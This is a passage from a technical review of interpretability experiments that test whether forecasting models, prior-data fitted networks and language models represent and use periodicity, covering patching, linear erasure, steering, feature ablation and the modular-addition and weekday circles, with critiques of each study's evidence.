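In a final experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether the original hidden state contains information about the required edit. They trained a linear readout to predict the edit from that state, then applied it to new inputs without giving it the Jacobian or correct answer for those inputs. For noisy sine waves, the gains range from 0.21 in Timer-XL to 0.73 in Chronos-2. Moirai reaches 0.40, although its forecasts barely change when the history changes.

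In a subset of 16 combinations, they also edited the hidden state along a direction taken from the parameter probe. The median gain was 0.03, compared with 0.59 for the predicted edits. The direction used to read a property can therefore differ from the direction that changes the forecast correctly.

### Waves added to real series

To test on more realistic data, Yang and colleagues added sinusoids to windows from three real datasets: ETTh1 (measurements from electricity transformers), Electricity and Weather. The two windows in each pair differed only in the added component. The reference change was the difference between the mathematical continuations of the two added components.

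The gain depended strongly on the wave's strength. On ETTh1, the gain pooled across windows was 0.09 when the wave's root-mean-square amplitude was a quarter of the background's standard deviation, and 0.67 when the two were equal. On Weather, it was 0.77 at equal strength. Trends were less reliable, with gains between −1.40 and −0.62 on ETTh1. Probes still recovered the added components well, with a median correlation of 0.94.

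These results extend the mismatch to real backgrounds, but they don't isolate the effect of changing the period. Yang and colleagues describe the pairs as differing in the added component and don't single out its frequency. The reference also doesn't account for how an ideal forecaster would interpret the background, which may contain its own cycles. Such a forecaster could reasonably treat a weak sinusoid as part of the background, so some of the low gain at low strength may be appropriate.

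### Does the forecast keep the wavelength?

A simpler test gives a more favourable result. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) also changed one parameter of a generator while keeping the noise fixed. They then estimated the parameter from the history and from the forecast and checked whether the two estimates agreed, rather than comparing changes step by step. They tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 with 200 steps of history and 200 steps of forecast.

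None of their six generators is a seasonal autoregression, so the closest is a sine wave. They used wavelengths of 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 steps, each with 50 noise sequences. Both models preserved the wavelength in every case. Some forecasts had a slightly different amplitude, and TimesFM 2.5 reduced the amplitude at some wavelengths.

The waves were easy to recognise because they had 200 times the variance of the noise. The wavelength estimate was insensitive to most errors. Jander and colleagues took it from the highest peak in the spectrum, so a forecast with the opposite phase would give the same wavelength despite being wrong at almost every step. If they used the default settings of their software, the spectrum of a 200-step forecast can have peaks only at multiples of 1/200 of a cycle per step, so any wavelength between about 80 and 133 steps would count as 100.

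The result shows that the two models' forecasts of clean waves repeat at roughly the right interval. This is consistent with their scores of 0.64 and 0.46 on noisy sine waves, because aligned gain also depends on phase and amplitude. Jander and colleagues suggest that the large share of cyclical series in the training data could explain the preserved wavelengths, but they did not test this by training models on other data.

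Both models did worse on a second repeating pattern, in which a line rises for a fixed number of steps and then falls for the same number. Chronos-2 began to fail when each direction lasted 50 steps, and TimesFM 2.5 when it lasted 25. At 50 steps, the full pattern repeats every 100, so the history contains two cycles, as it does for the longest sine wave. The number of visible cycles alone therefore cannot explain the failure. The shape of the cycle may matter, but Jander and colleagues measured this pattern by detecting its turning points, which could reveal errors that a spectral peak would not show.

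## Does editing or erasing decoded periodicity change the output?

Editing the periodic part of a hidden state changes the output in the expected way in small transformers trained on modular addition and in language models that answer questions about weekdays and sums. The evidence for the same effect in prior-data fitted networks is fairly good. Experiments on forecasting models are inconclusive because the edits either barely change the forecast or change much more than the targeted property.

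### Four kinds of edit

Patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Let h_A and h_B be the hidden states for two waves with different frequencies, and let *P* be the matrix that projects onto a chosen set of directions. The patched state is

h_new = h_A + P(h_B − h_A).

If replacing wave A's activity with wave B's along the chosen directions makes the output match the one for wave B, those directions carry the information the network needs to tell the two waves apart. Replacing the layer's whole state transfers everything, including phase and amplitude, so it cannot show which property matters.

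Linear erasure removes a property without replacing it. For a property with two classes, the simplest version deletes the direction that joins the two class means. The means then coincide, so logistic regression can no longer tell the classes apart. If the output gets worse, the network may depend on the property. Otherwise, the network may not use the property, or may also encode it nonlinearly.

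Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states to test whether this is enough to make a property appear in the output. The vector is usually the average difference between the hidden states for inputs with and without the property. Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head, to test whether the output depends on it. Most components have several functions, so a worse forecast after an ablation does not show that the component carried information about frequency.

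All four edits can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose a network has two activations. The first is 0 for slow waves and 1 for fast ones, and the second, which is 0 for every real input, is the output. Frequency is then linearly accessible, but the network doesn't use it. Patching a slow wave's activations with a fast wave's along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and changes the output from 0 to 0.5. A probe along the diagonal also separates slow from fast waves perfectly, so the experiment would look like proof that the network uses frequency.

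Makelov and colleagues described this kind of illusion in 2024. One precaution is to patch only directions along which real hidden states vary. In the example, only the first activation varies, and patching it leaves the output unchanged.

### Patching prior-data fitted networks

Sharma and colleagues measure how far a patch moves the prediction for wave A towards the prediction for wave B. With ŷ for the network's predictions, the causal effect is

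CE = 1 − MSE(ŷ_patched, ŷ_B) / MSE(ŷ_A, ŷ_B).

They first replaced DVA-PFN's entire hidden state for wave A with its state for wave B, using 50 pairs of waves whose frequencies were at least 1 Hz apart. Replacing the state before the first block had an effect of 0, because the state at that point encodes only the times to predict, which both waves share. From the second block onwards, the effect was 0.999, and the prediction followed wave B even though later blocks still received wave A's values. One block is therefore enough for the hidden state to take in the information needed for the prediction.

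To narrow this down, they split the hidden states into principal components, ranked the components by their correlation with frequency, and patched only some of them. The table gives results for DVA-PFN, which has 128 directions, and for a six-block nanoTabPFN with 192, trained only on decision trees:

| Network | Directions patched | Most correlated with frequency | Random | Least correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
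| nanoTabPFN | 4 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| nanoTabPFN | 16 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| nanoTabPFN | 64 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| DVA-PFN | 2 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| DVA-PFN | 16 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| DVA-PFN | 32 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The directions that follow frequency affect the output more than random ones do. In TabPFN 2.5, random directions had a meaningful effect only when the patch included more than 100 of the 192 directions. In nanoTabPFN, the advantage over random directions was zero for the first 100 training steps and rose steeply between steps 250 and 1,000, while the network's predictions improved on the kind of data it was trained on.

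An effect of 0.68 can occur when the prediction has moved only 43% of the way, however. Suppose the two predictions, A and B, are waves of amplitude 1 with clearly different frequencies, so that the mean squared difference between them is 1. A blend of 57% wave A and 43% wave B would score 0.68. A patch that flattened the prediction to zero would score 0.5 without transferring any frequency, because the mean squared difference from wave B would be 0.5. The patches of 64 directions in nanoTabPFN and 32 in DVA-PFN are therefore better evidence of a real transfer than the patches of 16.

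The patched directions probably carry phase as well as frequency. If a patch changed the prediction's frequency to that of wave B but kept wave A's phase, the effect would be about cos(φ_A − φ_B), where φ_A and φ_B are the two waves' phases. This cosine averages to zero over random phases. The waves used to test nanoTabPFN had random phases, so a high average effect requires the patch to transfer phase too.

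Random directions are also a weak control. Sixteen of them hold on average only 8% of the variance in nanoTabPFN's hidden states, while the directions most correlated with frequency may hold far more. If so, patching the frequency-correlated directions would replace more of the difference between the two states, regardless of what those directions encode. A fairer control would use directions with equally high variance but no correlation with frequency.

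Sharma and colleagues also patched TabPFN 2.5 on eight pairs of real datasets with 5 to 499 features. They ranked the directions by variance alone because real data have no known frequency. This also prevented them from choosing directions that happened to give the desired result. In the middle of the network, the top 64 of 192 directions transferred 85% to 95% of the effect of a full replacement in seven pairs and 59% in the eighth. Random sets of the same size transferred 6% to 35%.

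The effect was just as concentrated (93%) in a control pair where Sharma and colleagues had shuffled the donor's target values so that they had no relation to its features. As they acknowledge, this part of the experiment therefore shows that the 64 directions carry the influence of the examples in general, but it does not identify a spectral property.

### Erasing a frequency band in Chronos-Bolt

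In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani and colleagues label waves between 2 and 250 Hz as low or high frequency, a distinction their probes had recovered almost perfectly, and then erase it with LEACE. This method removes all correlation between the label and the activations while changing the hidden states as little as possible. They fit the erasers in layer order, keeping the earlier ones active, so that each removes whatever linear trace of the label remains at its layer.

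The edited model then continues each wave for 512 steps, in blocks of 64. The researchers take the highest peak in the spectrum of the continuation as its frequency and compare it with the true one:

| Where they erased the distinction | Root-mean-square error (Hz) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 137.71 |
| First decoder block | 137.55 |
| Fourth decoder block | 139.92 |
| Output layer | 134.25 |
| All four decoder blocks | 139.04 |
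| All four blocks and the output layer | 140.11 |
| Last three blocks and the output layer | 140.75 |

The most harmful edit raised the error by 3.04 Hz, while erasing the distinction at the output layer alone lowered it by 3.46 Hz. Pagani and colleagues calculate that the error would be about 145.06 Hz if the model lost all frequency information and its continuations collapsed to 0 Hz. Because no edit raised the error that far, they conclude that the model encodes frequency redundantly, probably partly in nonlinear form or in attention components that the erasure did not affect. They suggest that later layers may compensate for an edit, as researchers have observed in language models.

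These numbers are weak evidence for redundancy because the unedited model was already failing. It continued waves accurately only up to about 25 Hz, and its output collapsed above 130 Hz. A program that always produced a 126 Hz wave would have an error of only 72 Hz. The measure also hardly depends on the waves that the model could continue. If an edit had turned every wave up to 25 Hz into a flat line, the overall error would have risen by less than 0.1 Hz. Most of the measured changes therefore probably come from frequencies that the unedited model could not reproduce.

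The erased label was also unnecessary for the waves that the model handled well. All frequencies up to 25 Hz belong to the low class, so the label does not separate 10 Hz from 20 Hz. If one activation encodes the class and another encodes the position within it, erasing the first leaves enough information to continue a slow wave correctly. The experiment therefore does not show whether the model represents frequency redundantly or whether the forecast never needed the class label. Pagani and colleagues do not report the effect of erasing an unrelated direction, which would show how much damage any edit of this size causes.

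### Steering a flat series towards a wave

In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński and colleagues add periodicity instead of removing it. For each layer *i*, they compute the median hidden states of a set of sinusoids and of a set of flat series, with a separate vector for every token. The difference between the two medians is a steering matrix S_i. While the model processes a new flat series, they change the hidden states at every layer to

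h_i + λS_i,

where λ sets the strength of the edit. MOMENT's reconstructions and Chronos's forecasts then oscillate, although the input is flat. Combining this matrix with one for an upward trend produced a rising wave. Steering a single token did not achieve the intended result, so they had to steer all of them. MOMENT worked with a strength of 1, while Chronos needed about 0.1.

The experiment shows that changing the hidden states can make these models produce a wave, but this is a modest finding. The hidden state of a flat series should be close to the median for flat series. At full strength, a single edit would therefore produce

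h_i + S_i ≈ M_flat + (M_sine − M_flat) = M_sine,

where M_flat and M_sine are the two medians. This is nearly the same as replacing the flat series' whole state with that of a wave, which should produce a wave in any model that can reconstruct one. Because the example waves had no phase term, the matrix may also contain the position of every peak. The result therefore does not isolate a direction for periodicity, or show that the model uses the direction that a probe finds.

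Editing every layer may also push the model into unusual states. After the first edit, later layers already receive a state resembling that of a wave, so adding the matrix again overshoots. If each layer passed its input on almost unchanged, 24 full-strength edits would move the state about 24 times as far as the natural difference. This could explain why Chronos needed a weaker edit, but Wiliński and colleagues do not test it.

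The evidence for this effect is mainly plots of individual outputs. A stronger test would steer a wave from one frequency to another and check whether the forecast continued smoothly at the new frequency.

### Removing features from Chronos

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features and hope each corresponds to an understandable property. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features at six places in Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million weights, allowing 64 features to be active at a time. If a feature's activity correlated strongly enough with a property of synthetic series, he labelled the feature with the property it correlated with most.

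To ablate a feature, Mishra set it to zero, rebuilt the hidden state from the remaining features, and let Chronos finish its forecast. The data came from the ETT collection of electricity-transformer measurements. He measured forecast error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual value and is lower for better forecasts:

| Encoder block | Seasonality features | Upward level-shift features | Mean rise in error from removing one feature | Largest rise | Error as he removed up to 64 features |
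|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 66 | 3.05 | 26.32 | from 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 45 | 1,024 | 5.15 | 38.61 | from 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 1,439 | 1,097 | 3.73 | 11.65 | from 3.62 to 2.73 |

Removing features harmed the forecasts most at block 11, which has many features for sudden changes and few for seasonality. At block 23, where seasonality is the most common label, removing 64 features improved the forecasts. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than recognising periodic patterns.

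The comparison does not support this conclusion well, because it compares layers instead of types of feature. Block 23 has slightly more upward level-shift features than block 11, so their number cannot explain why block 11 matters more. Three quarters of the features at block 11 have no label, and Mishra does not report a label for the feature whose removal caused the largest rise. A direct test would remove the seasonality features and, separately, an equal number of level-shift features from the same layer, then compare the damage on periodic series.

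The rise in error also seems to include damage unrelated to the removed feature. In a larger run at block 23, Mishra removed each of 200 features separately, and the error rose by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. When he removed the same number of features cumulatively, the error hardly changed, going from 3.59 to 3.58. Both results make sense if nearly all of the 2.37 comes from replacing the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which happens whichever feature he removes. This would also explain why the starting errors differ so much between blocks, even though the model and the data are the same.

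Mishra found that all 392 single-feature ablations raised the error, and he takes this as evidence that every tested feature matters. That does not follow if reconstruction alone raises the error. A few features at blocks 5 and 11 do seem important, since removing them raised the error about 30 times as much as was typical for their layer. The experiment does not establish whether Chronos uses its seasonality features.

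### Copying the previous cycle

A forecaster can continue a periodic series without an explicit frequency by finding where in the history the same pattern last occurred and copying what came next. For a noise-free series with period *P*, the forecast x̂_t = x_{t−P} is exact.

Attention is well suited to this kind of copying. An attention head compares a query vector *q* for the step it is predicting with a key vector k_i for each earlier position, and outputs a weighted average of value vectors v_i:

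output = Σ w_i v_i, with w_i proportional to exp(q · k_i / √d),

where *d* is the number of entries in each query and key. If one key matches the query much better than the others, almost all the weight falls on that position and the head copies its value. If many keys match about equally well, the head averages over them.

In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) removed the 32% of heads in Chronos with the most diffuse attention, and the model still repeated sequences from its history. However, removing a single sharply focused head could break the repetition. In such heads, the attention weights form a diagonal band, so each forecast step attends to the position a fixed number of steps earlier.

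*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) illustrates copying with examples that change only the input. On a perfect sine wave, Chronos copies the history, and its forecast is better than Chronos-Bolt's. When the same wave grows and then shrinks, copying harms Chronos's forecast, and Chronos-Bolt does much better by relying on the recent past. When the history leaves out the growing part, Chronos has no misleading pattern to copy, and its forecast partly follows the shrinking wave.

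Erasing a decoded frequency might also have little effect if the model forecasts by copying. The period would then affect the forecast by determining which positions match, and deleting a frequency direction from the hidden states at the output end could leave that matching intact. No experiment has yet erased frequency and then checked whether the focused heads still attend one period back.

Bao and colleagues also report that forecasting models contain many redundant parts, especially in the middle layers. Across several leading models, they could remove 28% of the attention heads and some feed-forward layers, and performance on a standard benchmark fell by at most 6%. The pruned TimesFM 2.5 preserved the seasonal shape of the example forecasts. But the benchmark covers many kinds of series, so the average does not show which parts matter for periodic ones. They also claim to have identified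 heads responsible for seasonality bias, a tendency of some models to forecast a single frequency.

Comparing the damage on periodic and other inputs makes an ablation more informative. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes an experiment that removed 476 components of a language model one at a time and recorded how much the prediction loss rose:

| Component | Rise on periodic series | Rise on control inputs |
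|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer 1 | 5.75 | 2.31 |
| Attention head 4 in layer 1 | 4.50 | 0.69 |
| Attention head 0 in layer 20 | 3.40 | 0.13 |
| Attention head 6 in layer 13 | 3.35 | 2.56 |

The last two heads look equally important on periodic series, but only the layer 20 head is specific to such series. That specificity does not establish that the head processes frequency. The paper suggests that the most important components together track repetition in general, since they also matter for repetitive text.

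*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) combines probes with ablation in PatchTST, a forecaster trained on a single dataset. One probe targets spectral entropy, which is low when a patch contains a clean oscillation and high when it contains noise. Spectral entropy and two related properties become linearly accessible mainly in the feed-forward layers. A version trained without attention reached almost the same total gain in accessibility, and its forecasting performance was within a few per cent of the full model's. Feed-forward layers are therefore nearly sufficient for these forecasts, but Kim and Kim stress that this does not show the model uses the individual properties their probes recover.

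### Rotations in modular addition

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest case of a network using periodic features. The network is a small transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It represents each number *a* as a point on each of five circles, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where *w* is a different multiple of 2π/113 for each circle.

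Adding *b* to *a* corresponds to a rotation by the angle wb, which the network can compute from products of the coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The score of each possible answer *c* is then approximately a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. All five cosines equal 1 when *c* is the correct answer. For a wrong answer, some of them are smaller, so the correct answer has the highest score.

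Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing the five frequencies from the network's computation destroyed its performance, while removing all the others left performance unchanged or slightly improved it. The second result shows that not every edit of this kind breaks the network.

These ablations show which features the network needs, but they are less informative about how it combines them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can solve the task with the same circles and a different calculation. Instead of rotating one point by the angle of the other, these networks start from the average of the two points:

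½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The direction of the average depends on the sum, but its length depends on the difference between the two numbers. If the points lie on opposite sides of a circle, their average is close to zero and contains almost no information about the sum, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies. Removing the circles would break both kinds of network, so a successful ablation does not show which of the two calculations a network uses.

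### Days, months and sums in language models

Engels and colleagues ran a more specific test on the circles that language models form for days and months. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days after Monday. They then edited only the part of the hidden state in the plane of the circle, moving it from one day to another. The models' answers shifted towards the correct answers for the new day. In early layers, the edit worked nearly as well as replacing the entire hidden state.

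This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy because the researchers knew in advance which answer the edit should produce. A random disturbance might make a model fail, but is unlikely to make the model consistently output the day that fits the edit.

The circles explain only part of the behaviour. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, but Engels and colleagues did not fully work out how the models combine the starting day with the number of days to add. A circular representation alone is not enough for calendar arithmetic, since GPT-2 also has a circle for weekdays but answered only eight weekday questions correctly, one more than expected from guessing.

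Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on ordinary addition and tested whether it uses periodic features to do the task. Each layer raises or lowers the scores of possible answers, and these changes form waves along the number line. The researchers removed either the slow waves or the fast ones from the contribution of one type of layer. The unedited model answered 99.7% of the sums correctly.

| Type of layer | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
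|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 36% | 98% |
| Attention | 99% | 78% |

The feed-forward layers thus mainly supply slow waves, which determine the approximate size of the answer. The attention layers contribute more of the fast waves, which distinguish neighbouring numbers, for example by whether they are even or odd. Zhou and colleagues edited the contributions to the answer, so the experiment shows which waves the output depends on, but not how the model calculates them from the two inputs.

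Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) address that calculation in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, which tests GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers up to 99. They fitted each number's hidden state with a combination of the number itself and sines and cosines with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The linear term stretches the circles into a helix. To test whether the models use this shape, they replaced a number's hidden state with its fitted version. The fitted states preserved much of the information the models needed to answer correctly, and did so better than polynomial fits with the same number of terms.

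Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by combining two helices into the helix of the sum, much like the rotation in modular addition. The patches support the claim that the models use the helix, but the researchers could not identify the exact operations that combine the two helices. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) instead attribute arithmetic in language models to many neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as activating when the answer lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. The two accounts may be compatible, since neurons could read such remainders from periodic features.

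### Strong and inconclusive tests

The calendar experiment is convincing because it changes a small, known part of the hidden state and the new answer can be predicted. In the modular addition experiment, the only predicted effect is that the network will fail, but the results also show that removing everything else does no harm. In prior-data fitted networks, patching a minority of directions moves predictions towards a known target. These patches are less specific to frequency because the same directions also seem to carry phase.

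None of the edits to forecasters meets these standards. The erasure in Chronos-Bolt removed a distinction that the model did not need for the waves it could continue. Steering replaced most of the hidden state, and the feature ablations did not separate seasonality from other properties. In other forecasters, Yang and colleagues calculated their edits from the correct answer, and Mavani and colleagues targeted burstiness, which is not a periodic property.

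The language models and small transformers were also easier to test than forecasting models. Their answers come from a fixed list, so a change from Wednesday to Friday is unambiguous. An edit to a forecasting model can produce the right frequency and still fail because it disturbs the phase.
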